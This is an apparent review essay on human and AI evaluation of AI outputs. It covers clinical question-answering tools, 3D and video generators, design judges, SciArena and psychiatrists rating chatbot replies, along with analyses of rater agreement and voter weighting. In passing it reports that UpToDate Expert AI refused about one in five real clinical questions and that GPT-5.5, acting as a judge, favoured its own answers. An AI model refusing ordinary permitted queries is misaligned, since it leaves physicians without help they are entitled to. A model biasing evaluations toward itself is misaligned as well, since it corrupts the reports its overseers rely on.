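In June 2026, researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone reported in *Nature Medicine* that general AI models had beaten two specialized clinical tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, which answers physicians' questions from the medical literature. Soon afterward, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that OpenEvidence had beaten the general models on a set of questions they call Real-POCQi. In both studies, physicians judged answers to real questions from other physicians without knowing which system had written each answer.

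Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes the NYU study and the quarrel that followed, and Feng and colleagues add details about its design.

| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100, from an institutional version of ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Matched to their specialty | Not as far as is known | Yes |
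| Method | Scored each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | Compared two answers |
| Criteria | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety | Accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking, completeness |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialized tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

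Feng and colleagues measured success by the "win difference", the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 points, Gemini and Claude were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1. If a tie counts as half a win, OpenEvidence's result is equivalent to a lead of about 88 rating points over its average rival. Its largest win difference, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources. Physicians often saw little difference between the answers. For example, they rated OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 equally accurate in about 40% of the comparisons between the two.

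Medical Republic's *Ouch* reports that when the NYU team tested the specialized tools, reviewers flagged 52 errors in OpenEvidence's answers, including omissions that could affect safety, and UpToDate refused to answer one in five of the real questions.

Commercial interests have raised suspicion about both studies. OpenEvidence alleges that the NYU researchers asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it turned them down. Eric Oermann, who led the study, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the graders.

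#### What could explain the conflict

The newer versions of Claude and GPT in the second study probably don't explain the difference, since they should do better against OpenEvidence, not worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies, but it doesn't publish version numbers.

The source of the questions is a more promising explanation. In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. Physicians may send different problems to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, like a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other physicians do the same, each study may have tested the winning tool on the tasks that tool does best.

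But the source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with grading rubrics. On these questions, the general models won in the NYU study, while OpenEvidence had an accuracy win difference of 14.1 points in the study by Feng and colleagues. The main difference here was the judges. The NYU team used three AI models to grade the answers, and Feng and colleagues used physicians. OpenEvidence also objects that the general models may have seen the benchmark's answers in training.

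When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons on Real-POCQi, however, the AI judges also generally preferred OpenEvidence. They disagreed with the physicians mainly about the order of the other systems. GPT-5.5 in particular favored its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last.

The criteria gave both the general models and OpenEvidence some advantage. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who also worked on the skin diagnosis study, told Spichak that the NYU ratings would favor the general models because they are more fluent and conversational. Feng and colleagues asked about sources and ease of checking, which are strengths of OpenEvidence because it is built on medical literature. But OpenEvidence also won on accuracy and completeness, which the NYU physicians had rated too.

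The graders may matter more. The twelve physicians in the NYU study came from one hospital system and may share habits and preferences. They also weren't matched to questions by specialty, so a cardiologist might have graded an answer about skin cancer. But three physicians rated each answer in the NYU study, while Real-POCQi has fewer than two comparisons per question. The specialists in Real-POCQi did not agree especially well. Kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria, below the range usually called "moderate", and only 0.09 on ease of checking.

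The 149 specialists were also not a random sample. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the specialists had an OpenEvidence account and may have recognized or grown used to its style. Those without an account also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin, so familiarity probably explains only part of its lead.

Length influenced these specialists as well. Every system, even GPT-5.5, won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. Length doesn't make an answer more accurate, though physicians may have counted omissions as inaccuracies. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may help explain why it came last. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

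The way the researchers collected the answers could matter too. Feng and colleagues obtained OpenEvidence's answers through a direct software connection, because copying them from the website can garble or cut off the text. If the NYU team copied them by hand, that may have caused some of the disorganization its reviewers flagged.

Testing any of these explanations properly requires the NYU team's full set of questions, but the team has published only a sample. With the full set, specialists could use the same criteria to compare the systems' answers to both groups of questions. If the winner still changed with the source of the questions, a hospital would need to know what its own doctors ask before choosing a tool. If OpenEvidence won on both sets, the choice of graders or the scoring method would more likely explain the conflict.

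## Generated 3D models and video: appearance and technical quality

Even an expert may not be able to judge a generated 3D model by looking at it carefully. An animator may not find out what is wrong with a model until they try to bend its arm, whereas a physician can spot a wrong dose by reading the answer.

### Why a good-looking model can be hard to use

Most 3D models in games and films are meshes, which are surfaces made of flat polygons joined at their edges. 3D artists call the arrangement of these polygons the mesh's topology. A texture is an image wrapped around the mesh to give it color and fine detail. Textures can make a crude shape look good, for instance by showing buttons and folds on a jacket that is really a smooth tube.

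Suppose a game studio generates two goblins that look the same on screen. Goblin A has 60,000 triangles arranged with no pattern. Goblin B has 6,000 polygons, with rings of edges around the elbows, knees and mouth. When an animator bends the elbows, A's surface crumples, while B's folds neatly along the rings. The game developer will also prefer B, because the computer has to draw every polygon many times a second. Twenty copies of A take 1.2 million polygons, compared with 120,000 for B.

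Some AI models produce Gaussian splats instead of meshes. A splat is a cloud of small, soft, colored blobs that blend into a solid-looking object from any angle. Splats often look better than meshes, but they need more computing power, and many common animation and editing tools don't work with them.

### 3D Arena

*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a voting site that opened in June 2024 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. By May 30, 2025, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes on 19 AI models that turn a picture into a 3D object. The test pictures were 100 AI-generated images of single objects. Voters saw two objects side by side without being told which models had made them. They could rotate the objects, zoom in, and switch to a wireframe view that shows the edges of the polygons. The site displayed each object's polygon count but gave voters almost no guidance on what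 to look for.

Voters could therefore see some signs of technical quality, but they could not bend a figure's arm, edit an object's surface or load it into a game. Ebert does not report how often voters opened the wireframe view, and those who did would have needed to know what good topology looks like to judge it.

The ratings favored objects that look good immediately. The first two rows below compare group averages, and the other two compare single entries on the leaderboard:

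| Comparison | Ratings | Lead | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured against untextured meshes | 1241 and 1097 | 144 | 70% |
| Splats against meshes | 1215 and 1199 | 17 | 52% |
| TRELLIS as a splat against TRELLIS as a mesh | 1384 and 1306 | 78 | 61% |
| InstantMesh against InstantMesh with rebuilt topology | 1278 and 1016 | 262 | 82% |

The textured and untextured meshes came from different AI models, so the 144-point lead does not isolate the effect of adding texture to a given shape. Judging by the published ratings, the untextured group seems to have only four entries, some of which may have been weak in other ways. One of them, Hi3DGen, still beat several textured models, so voters paid some attention to shape.

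The 17-point lead for splats is even less informative. It comes from comparing three splat entries with sixteen mesh entries, weighted by votes. One weak entry, LGM, has 61% of the splat votes and lowers their average. If every entry is weighted equally, splats lead by more than 80 points. The TRELLIS comparison is better evidence because the same AI model produced both versions. But the site showed splats without lighting effects, which made them bright and vivid, while meshes depended on the viewer's default lights, so some of the 78 points may come from the display.

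The last row is the most worrying for animators. That entry, IM-MA, uses a program called MeshAnything to rebuild the topology of a mesh from InstantMesh, with far fewer polygons and a more orderly structure. It came 18th out of 19 and won 19% of its battles. This doesn't prove that voters dislike clean topology, because a mesh with fewer than 1,000 polygons also loses visible detail, and IM-MA seems to have had no texture. No one tested whether its meshes were easier to animate.

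Ebert concludes that voters favor visual impact over what professional work requires. This is plausible, but the evidence about professionals comes from textbooks and informal comments, not from ratings by animators. 3D Arena had no expert group, so it can't show a gap between experts and the crowd. Some voters may well be animators. Others may only want an attractive object for a web page, for which a vivid splat is a sensible choice.

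The site's fraud check flagged 31 accounts whose votes differed from the majority's far more than chance would explain. Like Arena's filter for unusual voters, this check could flag specialists by mistake.

### Testing a model in use

Ebert recommends a separate vote on topology, with its own ranking, in which people would see only the wireframe and the polygon count. The paper also recommends tests designed for particular uses and comparisons of expert and general voters.

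Showing voters only the wireframes would stop textures from distracting them, but people who don't know where an elbow needs edges would still be guessing, so it makes more sense to have experts vote on the wireframes. An even better test would be to have animators pose both goblin models and record how long they spend on repairs. The result would depend much less on taste, though the test would cost far more than a vote.

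Some tests of graphic design have taken a small step in this direction by asking professionals what they would deliver to a client. *UI-Bench* (2025) used such a question in more than 4,000 expert comparisons of websites built by AI tools. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers made 1,019 blind choices between sets of designs for 185 tasks. The question makes designers think about the purpose of the work, but they still judge it only by looking. This is less of a problem for a poster than for a 3D character, which has to bend properly when animated. Neither test collected answers to the same question from non-designers.

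### Seven annotators in one video ranking

Generated videos can also look good while getting structure, timing, or cause and effect wrong. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, argue that evaluations overestimate progress because they emphasize visual quality over catching these failures. Results from Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, are consistent with this. They had an AI model grade six video generators from 1 to 5. Every generator averaged at least 4.5 for color harmony, but none averaged more than 3.5 for realistic gravity, friction and collisions.

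Unlike bad topology, a ball floating in midair is visible to anyone who watches for it, so good instructions may be enough for non-specialists to notice it. For their human study, Inbasekar and colleagues told annotators to judge how faithfully a video followed the prompt, not how polished it looked. In their example, annotators should choose a slightly flickering video of a basketball player landing a dunk over one in which the player moves smoothly but passes through the rim.

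Seven people cast 2,696 votes on 750 pairs of videos. They had to watch for at least ten seconds, could not declare a tie, and marked each winner as slightly, clearly or much better.

| Annotator | Votes | Share of all votes | Marked "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, a co-author | 750 | 27.8% | 56.5% |
| Expert 2 | 150 | 5.6% | 28.7% |
| Expert 3 | 99 | 3.7% | 16.2% |
| Expert 4 | 50 | 1.9% | 40.0% |
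| Outsider, mathematics | 750 | 27.8% | 5.2% |
| Outsider, social sciences | 750 | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| Outsider, visual art | 147 | 5.5% | 62.6% |

The three outsiders cast 61.1% of the votes, which Inbasekar and colleagues present as a safeguard against expert bias. The distinction between expert and outsider is rather loose, since someone trained in visual art may know more about composition than an expert in video generation. The co-author alone cast 71% of the expert votes, so a separate expert ranking would mostly reflect one person's judgment.

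On average, two annotators chose the same video 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The co-author judged all 750 pairs twice and repeated 89.7% of the choices. If everyone had the same preferences and were equally consistent, they would agree with each other about 90% of the time too. The other annotators must have been less consistent, had different preferences, or both. They did not repeat the task, so we can't tell which from this study.

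The annotators also used the labels very differently. The mathematician almost never chose "much better", while the artist chose it for most pairs. This doesn't affect the main ranking, in which every vote counts as one win. But the researchers also used the votes to calibrate a second score, for which "slightly", "clearly" and "much" count as one, two and three. Based on each person's totals, the co-author's average vote would count about 39% more than the mathematician's. The researchers argue that the method handles such differences correctly because it weights votes and not people. But an annotator who often chooses "much better" still has more influence on the second score.

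For the main ranking, the researchers pooled all the votes into one Bradley-Terry model. Veo 3.1 Fast came first with 1614 points and Kling v2.6 Pro second with 1572, so Veo should beat Kling 56% of the time. The pooled figure would be the same if the outsiders preferred Veo 67% of the time and the experts only 39%. The paper doesn't give separate rankings for the two groups, so readers can't tell whether the experts would have put Kling first.

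The ratings' margins of error, about 20 points either way, don't account for how much the results depend on who voted. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples from the pooled votes, as if the votes were independent. But three people cast 83% of the votes, and three different people might have changed the ratings by more than 20 points.

The researchers published every vote with an anonymous label for the annotator, so anyone can calculate separate rankings. The co-author, the mathematician and the social scientist judged all 750 pairs, so their votes can be compared on the same videos. However, the co-author is only one expert and helped design the study, which makes them a poor substitute for a panel.

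### Designers and non-designers

*User acceptance of AI-generated cinematic concept art* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 191 design professionals and 193 people without a design background in China and South Korea rated pictures of science-fiction and fantasy film settings. Each person rated 20 of the 60 pictures, all made with Midjourney v5.2, an old image generator.

| Average rating, 1–5 | Design professionals | Non-designers |
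|---|---|---|
| Physically plausible | 3.13 | 2.96 |
| Suggests a story | 3.36 | 3.29 |
| Aesthetically appealing | 3.18 | 3.24 |
| Immersive | 3.12 | 2.90 |
| Acceptable for film work | 3.08 | 3.25 |

The professionals found the pictures slightly more immersive but slightly less acceptable for film work. Either difference could be due to chance, because a common correction for five comparisons requires a p-value below 0.01, and these were 0.017 and 0.026. The groups rated aesthetic appeal almost the same.

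This is a useful counterexample to the large gap between trained and general readers of fiction, but it is weaker than it seems. Participants counted as professionals if they had design education or a year's experience, and the researchers recruited through universities, so many of the professionals may have been students. Five experts had also checked the pictures beforehand and had two replaced.

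Designers and non-designers could give similar average ratings and still prefer different pictures. If designers give one picture a 4 and another a 2, and non-designers do the reverse, both groups average 3. Luo and colleagues did not compare the groups' ratings picture by picture, and they tested only one image generator, so the groups had no chance to rank generators differently.

Designers often disagree with each other too. In *DesignPref* (2025), 20 professional designers compared AI-generated app screens, and their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.25. This measure of agreement is related to kappa but works for any number of judges. WorldJen's mixed group had an alpha of 0.273, so professionals alone can disagree about as much as a mixed group.

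How much designers agree depends on what they are judging. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten designers rank graphics from four image generators on nine criteria. The designers agreed more than chance would predict on all nine, but only about as much as people agree in their preferences for sushi or films. Their shared preferences were roughly twice as strong on typography and spatial accuracy as on color harmony. A single overall vote would not show this difference between criteria.

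Asking designers to fix a design may reveal more than asking them to choose between two. For *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) worked with 21 professional designers at Apple. When the designers picked the better of two generated screens, six researchers who study how people use computers agreed with them 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the designers edited a screen, the researchers preferred the edited version to the original 76.1% of the time.

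The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an edited screen should be better than the original, while the other pairs were close to begin with. The six researchers also belonged to the study team, so the result is not evidence about the public. Editing is also slow; given the same time for each task, the designers made 1,063 choices but only 64 edits.

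## Scientific and mental-health answers: how far experts agree

Using expert judgment to correct a crowd's votes is simplest when all qualified experts would give the same verdict. The designers who compared app screens often disagreed with one another, and so did the physicians in Real-POCQi. Researchers who judge scientific answers seem to agree much more often, while psychiatrists who rated chatbots' replies to people in distress agreed very little.

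### SciArena's researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, such as how to keep a power supply stable while combining several kinds of renewable energy. A search system picks the 30 most relevant abstracts and passages from papers, and two AI models each use them to write a long answer with citations. The platform removes bold text and bullet points so they can't sway the vote. The person who asked the question then votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both bad".

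In the first phase, 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences asked the questions and voted. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had used AI tools to search the literature. A member of the team trained them for an hour. Many were early in their careers, and the first 25 engineers on the published list are all graduate students.

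The paper reports 20,832 votes: 9,107 for the first answer, 9,392 for the second, 1,746 ties and 587 for "both bad". It gives this total for both the first phase and the whole platform. The battles on the January 2026 leaderboard add up to nearly the same number, so the total probably includes later votes from the public. It is unclear how many votes came from the 102 researchers.

To measure agreement, Zhao and colleagues drew 100 questions from each field and had a second researcher with a similar background judge the same two answers to each one. They also had researchers repeat their own judgments after at least two weeks.

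| Field | Two researchers agree | Kappa | Same researcher agrees with earlier vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 82% | 0.76 | 94% |
| Healthcare | 87% | 0.82 | 91% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78% | 0.70 | 96% |
| Engineering | 82% | 0.75 | 93% |
| Average | 82% | 0.76 | 94% |

This is high agreement for a matter of preference. The kappa is weighted, so one vote for a win and one for a tie count as a smaller disagreement than two votes for opposite wins. Without the weighting, it would be about 0.70, judging by the overall mix of votes. Some pairs must also have been easy, since the best AI model on the leaderboard is 322 points ahead of the worst and should win 86% of their battles.

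The 12-point gap between 82% and 94% suggests that most of the researchers' disagreements were lasting differences of opinion rather than random error. The gap may slightly overstate this, because people can remember how they voted, and because the second researcher, who had not asked the question, may have wanted something different from the answer.

### Opening the vote to the public

SciArena later opened to everyone. A vote now counts if the voter accepts the terms of use and passes the same statistical check for unusual voting that Chatbot Arena uses. Public voters need no publications or training, so their votes are crowd votes.

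Three of SciArena's authors reviewed 150 of the newer votes, 50 each. They could not judge 17 because they didn't know the subject. Of the other 133, they found 98 (73.7%) clearly reasonable, 23 (17.3%) debatable and 12 (9.0%) wrong. Random voting would have produced about as many wrong votes as clearly reasonable ones, so the public did far better than chance. But the reviewers could see the votes they were labeling, which may have made them more forgiving, and only one person reviewed each vote. If researchers judged the same answers without seeing the public's choice, the result could be compared with the 82%.

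More encouragingly, SciArena's voters apparently consider whether a citation supports the text. Answers did better when their citations supported the text and worse when the citations were irrelevant or contradicted it. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with Search Arena, a voting platform for AI models that search the web, where irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. However, the two platforms have different questions and answers, and the analysis doesn't separate the trained researchers from the public.

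### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Mental health is a harder test of expert agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, which first appeared in January 2026, Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies. All three had trained in the United States and had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience. The research team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to all 90.

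The psychiatrists practiced with the rubric together for 90 minutes. Then each of them rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, without knowing which model had written it, for a total of 8,640 ratings.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies and not from differences between the raters or from error. Here is an invented example:

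| | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Reply 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Reply 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The replies' averages (4, 3 and 2) have a variance of 1, and the psychiatrists' averages (4 and 2) have a variance of 2. There is no residual variance, because the second psychiatrist is always two points stricter. The ICC is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.33, which researchers conventionally call "poor". It is this low because this version of the ICC counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, even though the two psychiatrists rank the replies identically and would agree in every pairwise comparison.

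The real results were worse than in the example:

| Dimension | A's average | B's average | C's average | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
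| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

With all dimensions pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so differences between the replies accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the ratings. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least about replies on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasize this pattern, but the ratings lay only 0.14 points further from their average on suicidal thoughts than on ADHD.

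### Three clinical philosophies

In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly passed replies that avoided harm even if they offered little help. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the user close the chat. C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. Since a chatbot can't know these, C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

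This explains the lowest figure in the table. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries because hardly any contained such a statement. A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this difference an irreducible conflict of values.

The rubric suggests a simpler explanation. A 4 required a "clear role statement", so C was applying the rubric fairly literally and A was not. The rubric also had no suitable score for a reply that lacked a disclaimer but otherwise stayed within the chatbot's role, because a 2 meant both a missing disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. Two careful people could score such a reply differently without disagreeing about how a chatbot should behave.

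The harm scores also fit the three philosophies poorly. In the rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 should mean that C saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues conclude that C saw the most danger and cite the scores as evidence that C was consistently strict. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C was the strictest on empathy and boundaries but the most lenient on harm.

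Another statistic in the study, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative just because some psychiatrists are consistently stricter than others. If one psychiatrist always gave a 4 and another always gave a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rated any reply above another.

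The study also had only one psychiatrist per philosophy, so it can't separate the effects of a philosophy from a psychiatrist's personal habits. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how stable the ratings were.

### What averaging does

Psychiatrist C gave a 2 for boundaries to 163 of the 170 replies that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In the rubric, a 4 means the chatbot stated its role clearly, and a 2 means it gave no disclaimer. The average of the two scores is 3, which means a partial disclaimer and slightly bossy advice, a description neither psychiatrist gave.

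This matters if a developer sets a pass mark or trains a model on the average score. It matters less for a ranking, because C gave nearly every reply the same score and so barely affected their order.

Averaging affects a ranking when experts prefer different replies. Suppose a user hints at suicidal thoughts. Reply 1 gives a crisis line and little else, while Reply 2 is warm and asks good questions but omits the crisis line. A psychiatrist who puts safety first scores them 5 and 2, and one who cares most about keeping the person talking scores them 2 and 5. Both replies average 3.5, the same as a reply that everyone finds mediocre. If a third psychiatrist also puts safety first, the averages become 4 and 3, and Reply 1 wins. If the third cares most about keeping the person talking, Reply 2 wins by the same margin. The winner then depends on whom the organizer happened to hire, which is why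 Jafari and colleagues describe averaging as a policy choice rather than a neutral calculation.

More experts would make the average more stable. With an ICC of 0.269, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average of three psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of 0.53, and that reaching 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists. Reaching 0.75 on boundaries would take 32. But the average would still depend on the panel's mix of views, and a panel with a different mix could reliably produce a different winner.

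### Criteria that experts can't fully explain

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of expert disagreement in a different field. Three language-technology researchers and six IT professionals scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. These experts also filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria and reasoning on some examples. Lin, Hirota and colleagues then tried to get Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, to reproduce each expert's scores.

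Adding an expert's criteria to a description of their background lowered the model's accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words. The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have described reasons they thought of later.

The model could also be a cause. In their text-classification study, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found that two models of similar size did worse with more detailed instructions, while most recent models did better.

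Another cause, according to Lin and colleagues, is that some criteria, such as a product's advantage over its competitors, depend on knowledge or values that the proposal doesn't contain. The model matched experts' scores 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% of the time on innovativeness. The 4% figure is weak evidence about experts, because random guessing among ten possible scores would be right 10% of the time. The model must have been using the wrong part of the scale.

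Experts also changed some of their own scores when they rescored some of the proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The paper doesn't say how many scores these percentages are based on, and it could be as few as eight. An expert can change a score by one point and still prefer the same proposal, so the result is less alarming than it looks beside SciArena's 94%.

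Lin and colleagues show how hard it is to imitate an expert, but they don't report how often two experts gave the same proposal the same score, so the study doesn't show how often experts agree.

### Texts that divide specialists

Nakamura and colleagues (September 2026) test more directly whether expertise resolves hard cases, though they use existing political texts rather than AI outputs. For two of their classification tasks, they recruited five specialists with doctorates in political science. Two decided whether passages from United Nations speeches treated climate change as a security issue, and three decided whether World Bank loan conditions concerned fiscal policy.

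Each specialist classified 20 texts: the 10 on which 13 AI models had agreed most and the 10 on which they had agreed least. The researchers, three doctoral students, also recorded their own answers and collected answers from crowd workers.

| How often two members of a group agree | Texts on which AI models agreed | Texts that divided AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
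| AI models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

Each text had only two possible labels, so random answers would agree about half the time. On the difficult texts, the specialists agreed only slightly more often than that, and no more often than the students. The sample is small, but the drop in agreement from 93% to 60% is large, and it shows that a panel's overall agreement can depend heavily on how many hard cases its organizer includes.

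### Unclear instructions or several legitimate standards?

These experts may disagree because their guidelines or training are inadequate, or because a profession can have several legitimate standards, as Jafari and colleagues conclude about psychiatry.

Good evidence suggests that better instructions help. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of coding rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. When the three students classified the same texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Writing the new rules themselves surely helped the students, but the rules also improved the work of crowd workers who hadn't written them.

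VERA-MH, a test of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, shows a similar change among clinicians. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, in which 15 licensed clinicians rated 75 conversations. Any two of them gave the same rating only 43% of the time. The developers blamed limited training and unclear rating options. They revised the rubric, added training and practice sessions, and gave clinicians a detailed 30-item form.

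*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the next round, six clinicians rated 90 conversations and reached an alpha of 0.77. The 25% disagreement rate it gives is how often at least one of three clinicians dissented. Two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time, which is comparable to the earlier 43% as a measure of agreement.

The instructions may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the conversations and the panel had also changed. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared its approach to care. In more than a quarter of the remaining disagreements between two clinicians, one saw best practice and the other saw a high potential for harm.

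A clear rule can also hide a disagreement about values. A chatbot loses points under VERA-MH's rubric if it doesn't say it is an AI, though the omission doesn't count as seriously harmful. Psychiatrists A and C could both apply that rule and give identical scores, while A still thought the disclaimer unnecessary. Jafari and colleagues worry that experts would conform in this way if they practiced together more.

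Training has not always worked, either. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, three clinicians reached an alpha of only 0.55 after two rounds of practice. The researchers attribute this to real differences in clinical judgment about when a criterion applies. One difficulty was how to ask about risk without raising new worries. The disagreement there could reflect different philosophies or a criterion that needs a better definition.

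*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) offers a third explanation, that raters often lack information. The study examined physicians' ratings in HealthBench, the public set of health conversations. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation, so few physicians could have been consistently much harsher than the others. But missing information explained only about 3%, and most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

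On this evidence, poor instructions cause a good part of the disagreement, probably including much of the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries. It is plausible but unproven that experts also disagree because they apply different, legitimate standards. The best support for this comes from SciArena's repeated votes, in which trained researchers stuck to their own choices when they voted again but still disagreed with each other.

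A better study would recruit several psychiatrists for each philosophy and have them declare it before rating. They would use a clear rubric that they had not written and rate the same replies again a few weeks later. They would judge separately whether a reply follows the rule and whether the rule is a good one. If unclear instructions were the problem, psychiatrists of different philosophies would agree on both questions. If there are several standards, they would agree on whether a reply follows the rule but disagree, mostly by declared philosophy, on whether the rule is good, and they would give the same answers weeks later.

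Such a split would show that the standards are stable, but not that they serve patients equally well. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people who received different kinds of reply and see who sought help. If disclaimers kept some users from relying too much on a chatbot but drove away others who had no one else to talk to, A and C could agree on the facts and still disagree about which harm matters more.

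## Weighting voters by their estimated reliability

Even trained specialists disagree, so a credential is only a rough guide to whose votes should count most. Several statistical methods instead estimate a reliability weight for each voter from the votes themselves, without using credentials. These methods handle careless voters well, but the weights depend mainly on how much a voter agrees with everyone else, so an outnumbered expert can look like a careless voter.

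### A weight for each voter

The basic Bradley-Terry model treats all voters alike. The extended version gives each voter *u* a weight, g_u:

P(voter u prefers i to j) = F(g_u × (s_i − s_j))

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of two AI models (the logarithms of their strengths), and F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A weight of 1 gives the basic model. If X is twice as strong as Y, the weight has this effect:

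| Voter's weight | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 33% |

A voter's weight is an exponent on the odds. Odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 for a voter with weight 2, and 1 to 1 for a voter with weight 0, who chooses at random. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) builds on an old idea from psychology that people compare noisy versions of the true scores. On this view, a lower weight means more noise.

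Nobody knows the scores or the weights in advance, so a computer looks for the values that make the observed votes most probable. It maximizes the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all votes of

log F(g_u × (score of the chosen model − score of the other model))

A common method alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the weights. The computer starts with every weight at 1 and estimates the scores. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the best weight for each voter, then holds the weights fixed and improves the scores, repeating both steps until nothing changes. Each vote affects the scores in proportion to the voter's weight and to how surprising the vote is.

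Suppose one voter picks X over Y in 80 of 100 battles, and another does so in 67. Their odds of picking X are about 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, and since 4 is 2 squared, the first voter's weight must be twice the second's. Weights of 20 and 10 would fit the votes as well as 2 and 1, because a smaller gap between the scores would offset the larger weights. The usual solution is to fix the average weight at 1, which makes the weights 1.33 and 0.67.

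A more serious ambiguity is that reversing the whole ranking and the sign of every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran their method from five random starting points without a rule to prevent this. Two runs produced one ranking, and the other three produced its reverse. They solved the problem by requiring the weights to add up to 1, which they justify by assuming that most voters judge responsibly, though this can't be confirmed from the votes alone.

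### Crowd-BT, am-ELO and BBQ

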